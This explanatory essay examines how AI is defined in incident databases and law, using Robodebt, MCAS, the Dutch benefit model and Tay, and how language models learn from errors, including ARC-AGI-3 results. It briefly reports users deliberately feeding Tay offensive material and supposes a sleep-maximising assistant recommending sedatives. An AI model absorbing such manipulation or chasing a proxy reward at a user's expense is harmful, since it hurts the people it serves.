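Tens of thousands of parents and carers, mostly from low-income families, were falsely accused of fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). People from ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

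The model was only one cause. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) also blames harsh rules, ruthless recovery of payments and officials who ignored warnings. Officials used the model to help choose which parents to investigate, but people had decided that a missing signature could be treated as fraud. Removing nationality from the model would have spread the accusations more evenly, but they would still have been unfair.

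Microsoft's chatbot Tay kept changing after its release. According to *Incident 6* in the AI Incident Database, Microsoft put Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within 24 hours, after it posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, note that Microsoft deployed Tay to learn from other Twitter users. They classify the failure as accidental, preventable with some difficulty, and introduced when the company conceived or designed the product.

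Of the four systems, Tay is the clearest example of learning after deployment, but it is a poor example of learning from error. Some users deliberately gave it offensive material, and nothing marked the resulting insults as mistakes. Journalists also reported that Tay would repeat a user's words on request, so some of its worst messages involved no learning.

Tay was also the easiest of the four to stop because its failure was public and obvious, whereas each person who received a false Robodebt notice saw only their own. Four cases are too few to show whether fixed programs generally do more harm than programs that learn. But they do show that a program can do serious harm without learning, since the two with fixed rules caused 346 deaths and hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts.

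### When is a failure an AI incident?

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and near harm involving AI, lists all four cases. Its editors don't claim to have settled what AI is. They say that, without clear definitions, they accept or reject reports under a set of rules that grows as new cases arrive.

Atherton and McGregor (2026) set out the current rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. They count as AI any machine capability that people commonly associate with human intelligence, such as prediction, perception, reasoning and language use. They define an AI system as an arrangement in which these capabilities play a meaningful role, which may also include fixed rules and human operators. To decide whether AI was involved in an incident, an editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.

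This is a loose version of the human-likeness criterion, and it doesn't require learning. Estimating someone's fortnightly income is arguably a crude prediction, so Robodebt might qualify. But editors listed Robodebt and MCAS in the database years before this version of the guide appeared, so those listings aren't evidence of how anyone would apply the new wording.

Annotators from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have added notes to the entries in the AI Incident Database. They wrote that Robodebt does not meet CSET's definition of AI, because it was probably a rules-based system without machine learning. They were unsure whether MCAS used machine learning or just sophisticated rules. Their note on the Dutch model refers to a description of it as a "self-learning black box algorithm". These notes are useful but not always reliable. For example, Robodebt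 is marked in one field as not being a use of AI in the public sector, although the same page lists a government department as the operator.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, runs its own incident monitor. Its entry *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020) calls MCAS an AI system because it makes automated decisions from sensor data to control the aircraft. By that reasoning, a thermostat is also an AI system. A program wrote the entry's summary, and the page carries a warning that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

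Scott and Yampolskiy defend including ordinary software. They argue that what people call AI today will probably have a duller name once it becomes commonplace, and that the failures of related software can indicate how AI might fail. Their examples go back to the Therac-25, a machine that gave patients overdoses of radiation in the 1980s. This policy is good for preventing accidents but bad for counting AI accidents from year to year, because the total will depend on how much ordinary software the editors included.

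### Five legal definitions

Laws need a more precise boundary than this, because people have to know whether a law applies to them. The main legal definitions differ widely in the role learning plays.

| Text | What makes a system AI | Role of learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US defence act, 2018 | Any one of five descriptions | One way to qualify |
| OECD, 2019 | Making predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives | None |
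| UK white paper, 2023 | Adaptivity and autonomy | Needed, but training before release is enough |
| OECD, 2023 | Inferring from input how to generate outputs | Systems vary in how adaptive they are |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Inferring from input how to generate outputs | Optional after deployment |

The US Congress defined artificial intelligence in 2018, in section 238(g) of the defence act for the 2019 fiscal year. Schuett quotes the definition's five descriptions. One covers systems that either cope with changing, unpredictable situations under little human supervision or "can learn from experience" and do better when given data. The others cover systems that solve tasks requiring human-like abilities, systems designed to think or act like a person, techniques that approximate a cognitive task, and systems designed to act rationally. Schuett notes that Russell and Norvig's categories strongly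 influenced the definition.

Congress thus accepted Schank's criterion and most of its rivals. A system is AI if it meets any one of the descriptions, so learning is sufficient but not necessary. The definition probably leaves out little that anyone calls AI, but it also covers a great deal else. It may cover MCAS, for example, which worked in unpredictable circumstances and arguably without significant oversight, since the pilots could not easily tell what it was doing.

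The OECD's 2019 definition is shorter and doesn't mention learning. Read literally, it covers a thermostat, which makes decisions that affect a real environment to meet an objective a person has set. It fits a chatbot less well, because it lists predictions, recommendations and decisions as outputs but not text or pictures.

In 2023 the OECD added "content" to the list of outputs in its definition of AI. It also dropped the requirement that people define the objectives, which may now be explicit or implicit. This suits systems like the maze program that learned to go to red things, an objective nobody gave it. The new text adds that AI systems differ in autonomy and in adaptiveness after deployment, but it doesn't set a minimum for either.

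Britain's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, gives learning a larger role. It identifies AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy. Adaptivity makes a system's reasoning hard to explain, and autonomy makes it hard to say who is responsible for the result. The government explicitly avoided a rigid legal definition and wanted existing regulators to apply these two characteristics in their own fields.

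"Adaptivity" in the British white paper covers systems that developers train either once or continually, so a frozen language model is adaptive. "Adaptiveness" in European law refers instead to change after deployment, so the same model is adaptive only if something else, such as a notes file, changes.

### The European line

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs. It adds that the system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The European Commission approved draft guidelines on this definition in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July.

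The European Commission explains adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system's behaviour change in use, so that the same input may produce a different result. It stresses that adaptiveness is something a system "may" have, so a system can be AI without it. A different result from the same input is not, by itself, a reliable sign of learning. A frozen language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can give two answers to the same question without learning anything in between.

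Since adaptiveness is optional, whether a system counts as AI under the Act depends mostly on whether it "infers". The Commission recognises two groups of techniques that make inference possible. One is machine learning, and the other is what the Act calls logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which people encode facts and rules and the program draws conclusions from them. The guidelines give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example, so MYCIN would probably count as AI even though it never learned.

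The guidelines exclude several kinds of simpler system:

- Programs that only carry out fixed instructions are outside the definition. Examples are a database search for last month's customers and software that calculates an average from a survey.
- Classical heuristics, which are hand-written methods for finding a good enough answer, are also outside. The example is a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions by a formula, without learning from data.
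- Simple statistical predictions don't count, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.
- Programs that speed up or approximate established methods of optimisation may fall outside even if they use machine learning. In one example, a trained model stands in for the slow calculation of cloud physics in a weather forecast.

The Commission excludes the cloud model in the weather example even though it learns from its errors, and counts MYCIN, which does not learn, as AI. In the Commission's reading, then, learning is neither necessary nor sufficient for AI. The Commission reasons that the cloud model's adjustments only make an existing calculation run better. It also suggests that long and established use may be a sign that a system does only basic data processing, which comes close to making official policy of the old complaint that whatever works stops being called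 AI.

Some of the Act's boundaries are hard to apply. Recital 12, part of its introductory explanation, excludes systems that automatically carry out rules defined only by people. But people also wrote all of MYCIN's rules. The difference must lie in how the programs use their rules, with the excluded systems executing them in a set order and MYCIN's inference engine working out which ones apply. Schank told companies not to mistake the inference engine for the AI.

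If an agency wrote its benefit rules as ordinary code, they would probably fall outside the Act. Giving the same rules to an inference engine might bring them under it, even though every claimant would receive the same payment. The guidelines also mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how these differ from the expert systems that are AI.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has promised in *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* to update the guidelines in light of practical experience. It expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, so the definition matters most for systems with a use that the Act classes as risky.

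### Counting the training instead

Lawmakers have added a different test for the most powerful models, based on how much computation went into training. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or a multiplication). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶. The California act counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

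A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter and each piece of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion pieces would need

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

just under the European threshold. With 400 billion parameters it would need 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is over the European threshold but well under the Californian one.

These rules measure learning by the computation used in training, so lessons that a system saves to a notes file don't count. Of two systems with the same skills, the thresholds are more likely to cover the one that learned less efficiently, which Chollet's measure would rate as less intelligent. A developer who finds a way to train a dangerous model with less computation may therefore escape the presumption. In the EU, the Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if it judges the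 model to be as capable as those above it.

Counting operations is practical because a developer can estimate the total before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. It is a sensible way to choose which models to examine more closely, provided that regulators don't treat a low count as proof of safety. Counting would have made no difference to Robodebt, MCAS, the Dutch model or Tay, all of which were far below either threshold.

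### Testing the definitions on the four cases

In the table below, only the database entries record what an organisation decided. The other columns apply interpretations of each text to the facts above, and no court or regulator has endorsed them. The last column follows the Commission's guidelines.

| Case | AI Incident Database | US, 2018 | OECD, 2019 | UK, 2023 | EU, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
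| Robodebt | Incident 57 | Arguable | Yes | No | Probably not |
| MCAS | Incident 3 | Arguable | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Dutch risk model | Incident 101 | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Tay | Incident 6 | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Yes |

The Dutch model's entry in the British column is uncertain because officials reviewed the applications it flagged, so the model may not count as autonomous. Robodebt probably fails the European test because its central step was calculating an average using a rule that people had written.

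The AI Act lists as high-risk AI systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. Robodebt reclaimed benefits, but the listing applies only to AI. If an authority replaced an averaging rule with a trained model, it would take on new legal duties even if the model made fewer mistakes.

There is a reasonable case for leaving such programs out of AI laws. People can find the fault in a hand-written rule by reading it, which they can't do with a trained model, so trained models may need additional law. Other laws still apply to the programs left out. Robodebt was unlawful without any AI act, and aviation regulators could ground the 737 MAX without deciding whether MCAS was intelligent.

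The defence that fixed rules can be read and checked works better for aircraft than for benefits. Aviation regulators already had the power to inspect software and stop flights, although this did not prevent the crashes. People who received Robodebt notices had to dispute them one by one, and nobody had explained the calculation to them, so a readable rule gave them little protection.

### What researchers and policy documents mean by AI

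In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020) investigated whether policymakers and researchers meant the same thing by "AI". In 2019 they surveyed two groups of AI researchers, of 98 and 86 people, and analysed 40 policy documents on AI from governments, companies and other organisations. They classified definitions as Russell and Norvig had, by whether each compares AI with people or with an ideal of correct thought or action.

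In one survey, 18 researchers wrote their own definitions, and 72% of these referred to an ideal. In the other, the researchers chose among four definitions, and 65% picked one that referred to an ideal. By contrast, 57% of the definitions in the policy documents emphasised a comparison with people. As a check, Krafft and colleagues searched for the word "human", which appeared in 28% of the researchers' definitions and 62% of those in the documents. Fifteen of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

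Krafft and colleagues also asked researchers which of six technologies relied on AI.

| Technology | Researchers who at least somewhat agreed that it was AI |
| --- | --- |
| Siri, Apple's voice assistant | 93% |
| Automated licence plate readers | 80% |
| Software that compares police booking photos | 74% |
| Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner | 60% |
| Infrared camera | 11% |
| Binoculars | 0% |

Members of the same team had earlier found that city employees in Seattle did not consider the plate readers or the photo software to be AI. If such employees had to report their city's AI systems, they might leave out surveillance tools that most researchers would include.

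Krafft and colleagues worry that comparing AI with people draws attention to hypothetical future machines and away from harmful systems already in use. The gap they found is probably real, since a different way of recruiting researchers gave similar results. But the researchers were volunteers, mostly from mailing lists, and just 18 wrote definitions. The two coders initially agreed on how to classify only 56% of those. The study also doesn't show that definitions change what policymakers pay attention to. And the worry is dated, because a definition based on resemblance to people now covers products in daily use, such as language models that hold conversations and write code. That definition may still exclude the plate reader.

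The study can't show how many people would require AI to learn, because two definitions that both require learning could be counted in different categories. Krafft and colleagues classified one of the four ready-made definitions, Google's "computer programming that learns and adapts", as an ideal of thought. But they used a Microsoft document, which described systems that learn from experience much as people do, as an example of comparing AI with people.

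### Whether laws should use the word at all

Schuett thinks lawmakers should stop trying to define AI for this purpose. A legal definition should be neither too broad nor too narrow, and it should also be precise, understandable, practical to apply and flexible enough to survive technical change. He finds that existing definitions of AI clearly meet only the flexibility requirement. He thinks better wording won't solve the problem, because the term covers systems with such different risks that any definition will be too broad.

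Schuett proposes that laws instead name the sources of the risk they aim to reduce. A source may be a technical approach (such as reinforcement learning), a use (such as facial recognition), or a capability (such as moving physical objects). None of these is enough by itself. For example, a vending machine and an industrial robot can both move objects, but only the robot is likely to crush somebody. He therefore recommends combining them. A law could cover, for instance, facial recognition systems that are based on supervised learning and used for law enforcement.

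One objection is that laws are full of vague words and courts manage to interpret them. Schuett replies that vagueness is a matter of degree, that "AI" is an extreme case, and that leaving the definition to judges only changes who has to solve the problem. Another objection is that the EU did use a single definition. Schuett was writing about the Commission's 2021 proposal, and he called the term an "empty shell" because a list of techniques and a list of high-risk uses set the real scope. The final Act dropped the list of techniques, and the list of high-risk uses now applies only to systems that meet the Act's definition of AI, so his description no longer fits.

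Krafft and colleagues argue for keeping one broad term. They want a definition that includes present and future systems, that people without technical training can understand, and that officials can use to decide what to report. They recommend the OECD's 2019 definition, partly because it makes clear that humans define the objectives, wording the OECD removed four years later. A broad term also covers dangerous uses nobody has thought of yet, whereas a list covers them only after lawmakers add them. Schuett accepts that new applications will almost certainly emerge.

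The choice of definition should depend on what the law requires. If officials only have to enter a system in a public register, including a few spreadsheets does little harm, and a broad definition is better than one that lets them overlook their license plate readers. If the law requires expensive testing or bans a product, Schuett's approach is fairer because its burdens fall on the systems that create the risk. A law can also use a broad definition for the register and narrower lists for the heavier duties. The AI Act comes close to this, but the Commission's exclusions make its broad term too narrow for a register.

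Naming a capability does not always avoid the old difficulties. For possible future laws on AGI, Schuett suggests regulating recursive self-improvement, which he defines as an agent's ability to improve its own performance iteratively. This is very close to Schank's definition of AI, and if a spam filter counts as an agent, it covers one that retrains itself every night.

Another of Schuett's examples, European data protection law, works much better. It already restricts some decisions that machines make without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. That description fits a Robodebt notice whether or not the program that issued it could learn.

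## 2020 to 2026: whether language models learn from their errors

### Prediction errors, then rewards

A language model learns from far more errors than any earlier program did, but almost all of this learning happens before its release. Developers start with pretraining, in which the model predicts each successive word of an enormous collection of text. For example, it might read "The forecast for tomorrow is" and have to predict the next word, "rain".

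| Candidate | Probability before | Gap | Probability after one correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rain | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.68 |
| snow | 0.3 | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 | 0.18 |
| fog | 0.2 | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 | 0.14 |

The model gives every candidate a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The quickest way to reduce the penalty, −ln *p*, is to move each score in proportion to its gap. In the table, adding the whole gap to each score reduces the penalty from 0.69 to 0.38. In practice, the training software can't edit the scores directly, because they depend on billions of parameters that also affect every other prediction. Instead, it traces the gaps back through the calculation, changes all the parameters slightly, and moves on to more text.

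A pretrained model continues whatever text it gets, true or false, so developers then train it with reinforcement learning. In one common version, the model makes eight attempts at a maths problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two are right, the average reward is 0.25. The software makes the words in the two correct attempts more likely, in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the words in the other six less likely, in proportion to 0.25. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing, so this way of learning from error needs an occasional success. It also reinforces mistakes in attempts that happen to reach the right answer, much as Turing's pain signal erased good choices along with bad ones.

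TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) credits the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with showing that a simple reward is enough to improve performance on very complex reasoning tasks. This method requires a way to check the answers. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, says that present models can automate work wherever they already have knowledge of the subject and can get exact feedback on whether their answers are right. Programming meets both conditions, since tests show whether the code works.

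Developers then usually freeze the parameters, partly because of the drawbacks that Tablan and colleagues listed, such as lost abilities and repeated safety checks. A company also normally runs the same parameters for all its customers. If the model kept learning from every conversation, one customer's mistaken correction could change everybody's answers, and malicious customers could try to corrupt it, as some Twitter users did with Tay.

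### Lessons kept as text

A model with frozen weights can still learn in context from a complaint or an error message. Many recent models also write out private reasoning before they reply, which lets them notice and correct a mistake before the user sees it.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a session exceeds that limit, the software running the model has to delete the oldest text or replace it with a summary, and either may lose the lesson of an early mistake.

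To carry a lesson into another session, the software has to store it as a note and retrieve it when it is relevant. Suppose an assistant gets a date wrong and saves a note that the customer writes the day before the month. When the customer asks for an invoice six weeks later, the software converts the request and all the notes into lists of numbers, designed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It then adds the notes whose lists are closest to the request's to the prompt. If the note about dates ranks below a dozen notes about invoices, it may be left out, and the model may repeat its error.

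### Asking a model to check its own answer

This helps only if the model can tell that it has made a mistake. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could find their own mistakes without outside help. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again. On school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after a second. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

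Some earlier studies had reported improvements, but their software used the answer key to stop the model once its answer was right. With that help, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on the maths problems. An answer key makes some improvement almost inevitable. If a model gets 76 out of 100 five-option questions right and retries only the 24 it got wrong, choosing at random among the other four options will correct six of them on average.

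A simple formula explains why reviewing can hurt a good model. If a model is right at first in a share *a* of cases, corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *d* of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ad*

If a model is 95.5% accurate, correcting half of its wrong answers raises its accuracy by 2.25 percentage points, but changing just 2.4% of its right answers to wrong ones cancels that gain. A model that is usually right should therefore hardly ever change its answers without new evidence.

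The instruction in this experiment was to find problems with the answer, which may have suggested to the model that there were some. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) notes that the result came from a particular prompt. Huang and colleagues therefore had good evidence that asking models to review their answers was a poor way to improve them in 2023, but much weaker evidence that models could not recognise their errors at all.

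*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues, similarly found no published case of a prompted model successfully correcting itself using only its own feedback, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction. Correction worked when models received reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running their code, and large-scale training could also teach models to correct themselves.

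Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried such training in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Training a model on transcripts of good corrections had worked badly, partly because the model learned to change little or nothing. The first stage of their method, SCoRe, rewards good second attempts while keeping first attempts close to what the original model would write, so that the model can't succeed by improving its first answer and repeating it. The second stage rewards both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

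They tested the method on Gemini 1.5 Flash with competition maths problems.

| | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before SCoRe | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 points |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 points |

A model could therefore learn in training to correct itself. But most of the improvement in its second attempt came from no longer making the first one worse.

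### Self-correction since 2025

More recent models often correct themselves without a separate request. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the written reasoning of models whose parameters are public and let them continue. The models often corrected the errors before they finished, sometimes by pointing them out and sometimes by continuing from the correct value without comment. Even models without special training in long reasoning did this. Silver and colleagues suggest that such training amplifies an ability the models already had.

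However, a planted error may be easier for a model to catch than a real one. If the model would normally have written 42 and an experimenter changes it to 47, the 47 conflicts with the model's own prediction. But if the model wrote 47 because it misunderstood the problem, the same misunderstanding may make 47 look right on review.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) finds that language models often miss errors in their own text that they correct when the same errors appear in a user's. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed much of this difference, which suggests that the models could have made many of the corrections but did not start looking for errors.

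*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the faulty step and producing a better answer. It reports that two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and a version of Claude, corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. It proposes that this is because stronger models make deeper errors.

A stronger model can correct a smaller share of its errors than a weaker one because the two start with different errors. If a weaker model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and then fixes a quarter of its 40 errors, it finishes with 70 correct. A stronger model that starts with 90 correct and fixes 15% of its ten errors finishes with 91 or 92. The stronger model already gets the easier questions right, so its lower correction rate may only mean that its remaining errors are harder to fix.

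Training can also make errors harder to notice. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* cites another 2026 study in which reinforcement learning made models overconfident, but training them to imitate examples did not. However, *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) argues that models can find their own errors when their reasoning is suitably structured.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026) still describes self-correction as limited without external feedback. It also finds that models' explanations of an error may not match the same models' accuracy and confidence in separate sessions. A sensible explanation of a mistake is therefore poor evidence that the model will avoid it next time. Even a successful correction changes only the current answer unless the lesson is stored.

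### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can remember what it learns at least until the end of a game. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, so a player that forgets those ideas will struggle.

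As in the first ARC test, the designers wanted players to need only very basic knowledge, so they avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols. They also tried to make the games different from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program that solved both was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Random moves should not solve a level more than once in 10,000 attempts, except on the easy opening levels.

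ARC Prize scores efficiency by comparing the number of actions with a human baseline. If a typical successful person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the system takes *a*, its score for that level is

(*h*/*a*)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the person therefore gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Extra credit for beating the person is capped. Later levels count more, with weights rising from 1 to 5 in a five-level game. A system that matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%. Thinking does not count as an action, so a system can reason for an hour before acting without lowering its score.

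ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the environments, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that an average person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores.

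When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best official score was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By the end of July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 about 30%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ in what they preserve between moves. The Standard harness keeps notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning and uses OpenAI's compaction method, which condenses a long session so that the model can continue from it. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort.

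| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected systems to need much more exploration than people even once they could solve the games, and it acknowledges that this was wrong for Astra.

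Astra invented a shorthand in its notes for the positions of objects, the rules and its unfinished plans. When researchers also let it run code, it wrote programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a route and another to predict the guards' patrols, and it checked its predictions against what happened. This is quite close to how Schank wanted programs to handle failed predictions. But Astra's parameters did not change, and without its notes or session history it would have to learn each game again.

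### The model or its software

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested at the launch that people may later date the creation of AGI to about that time, perhaps to this model. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that people were comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison was between 7.8% and 62.7%.

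The Next Web said that an assembled system had scored 99.9%, whereas the product on sale was a model. The best evidence for this distinction is in the bottom row of the table, where Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort, 34 points more than it scored on the Standard harness at maximum effort.

OpenAI had already argued in July that the official harness made its models look worse than they were. The harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of moves and short notes. It also deleted the oldest text once the record passed 175,000 characters, enough for about 42 pictures of the 4,096-cell grid at roughly one character per cell. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old text instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

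One way to judge where the learning took place is to check whether the harness contains knowledge of the games, as some do. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. People had learned how to play the first kind of game and put a useful strategy into the harness.

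The Provider Adapter supplies no strategy of this kind. It preserves the model's earlier observations and reasoning, so any information the model has about a particular game must come from playing it or from training. Memory alone cannot explain the result either. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features in OpenAI's July test and scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored more than 96% on the harder private ones at every setting. The harnesses may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large. Astra learned by using its memory, and the Standard harness removed part of that memory.

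The Standard score is still better for comparing companies' models, because it gives them all the same interface. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the adapter was inaccessible to rival developers, while The Next Web says it uses documented features any developer can call. Both could be true if any developer can use the features, but only with OpenAI's models. For comparisons with people, the adapter seems fairer, since the human testers could also remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

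Neither score shows how much Astra had learned before it saw the games. ARC Prize suspects that developers, deliberately or not, had trained earlier models on many puzzles like those in the first two ARC tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' usual numbering of colours in its reasoning, although its prompt did not mention the tests or give the numbering. Memorised answers are useless on private games, but a developer could still have trained Astra on many similar games, in which case the scores would partly measure learning in training.

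A system that takes few actions can still be expensive to run. Astra's best Standard run cost $26,098 for 55 private games, or about $475 per game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Notes for the next game, or the next model

Systems can also keep lessons after a game ends. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes software that revises a store of notes periodically and whenever the player loses or completes a level, while the language model itself stays unchanged. Each note has a confidence rating from 1, for an untested guess, to 5, for something repeatedly confirmed. Like Wang's NARS, the system can therefore act on a doubtful belief without treating it as established.

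One model can also use notes written by another. Bedi (2026) reports in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* that GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the public games and wrote manuals for them. In Agno's *ARC-AGI Arcade*, the software Bedi's company built for this experiment, a smaller Gemini model scored 37.33 without the manuals and 96.42 with them. This supports Simon's old point that machines can pass on expertise much more easily than people can.

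But the smaller model read manuals for the same games it then played, so it needed to explore much less. ARC Prize does not count scores on the public games, because a program that replays human moves gets 100% on them. As in Tablan and colleagues' experiment with bank customers, the notes helped with tasks that someone had already attempted. A stronger test would give the model manuals for 20 games and measure how quickly it learned the other five.

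### Long-term memory in a definition of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from human ability tests. Each ability contributes up to ten percentage points to an AI's score. One is long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information.

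OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% in total, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term storage, which was worth ten points, about a quarter of the 43 that GPT-5 lacked. Perfect storage would have raised GPT-5 only to 67%. A system that never learned anything after release could in principle score 90%, though Schank would not have considered it AI.

The size of the loss depends on how the ability scores are combined. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) gives storage a weight of 7% in an illustrative set, so a zero there would lower the total by seven points. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also discusses the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores. With nine scores of 100 and one of zero, the ordinary average is 90 but the geometric mean is zero. If the last score were 1, the geometric mean would be about 63.

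A geometric mean makes sense if every ability is indispensable. An assistant that forgets each conversation is a poor substitute for an employee who is supposed to learn the job, however well it writes. But it may be an excellent translator, so an overall score near zero would understate what it can do. An arithmetic mean with equal weights has the opposite fault, because it lets a high score in mathematics make up for having no memory.

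The score of zero also depends on what counts as part of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long context windows and searches of stored documents as workarounds that can hide the lack of real long-term memory. Someone who counts a notes file as part of the system would give the system some credit for memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related question of whether memory, tools and prompts are comparable between people and machines. It adds that a language model's success on human tests can't establish that the tests measure the same ability in the model as in people.

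### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton predict that agents will reach superhuman abilities by learning mainly from experience. Language models learned from text that people wrote, and Silver and Sutton argue that developers have used up most of the best text in important fields such as mathematics and science, or soon will. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* quotes them as saying that progress based only on human data is "demonstrably slowing".

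An agent's own experience does not run out in this way, and it becomes more useful as the agent improves, because a better agent reaches harder problems. Silver and Sutton's example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated about 100 million more. They want future agents to have one continuous stream of experience, act directly on the world, get their rewards from what happens there, and plan using what they have learned.

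They also think that human judgment limits what an agent can learn. If people reward an agent for plans that look good to them, it will not learn a better plan that they fail to appreciate. A health assistant could instead learn from measurements of its user's sleep over several months. This answers part of the objection to imitation, but somebody still has to choose the measurements, and an assistant that maximised hours of sleep might recommend sedatives.

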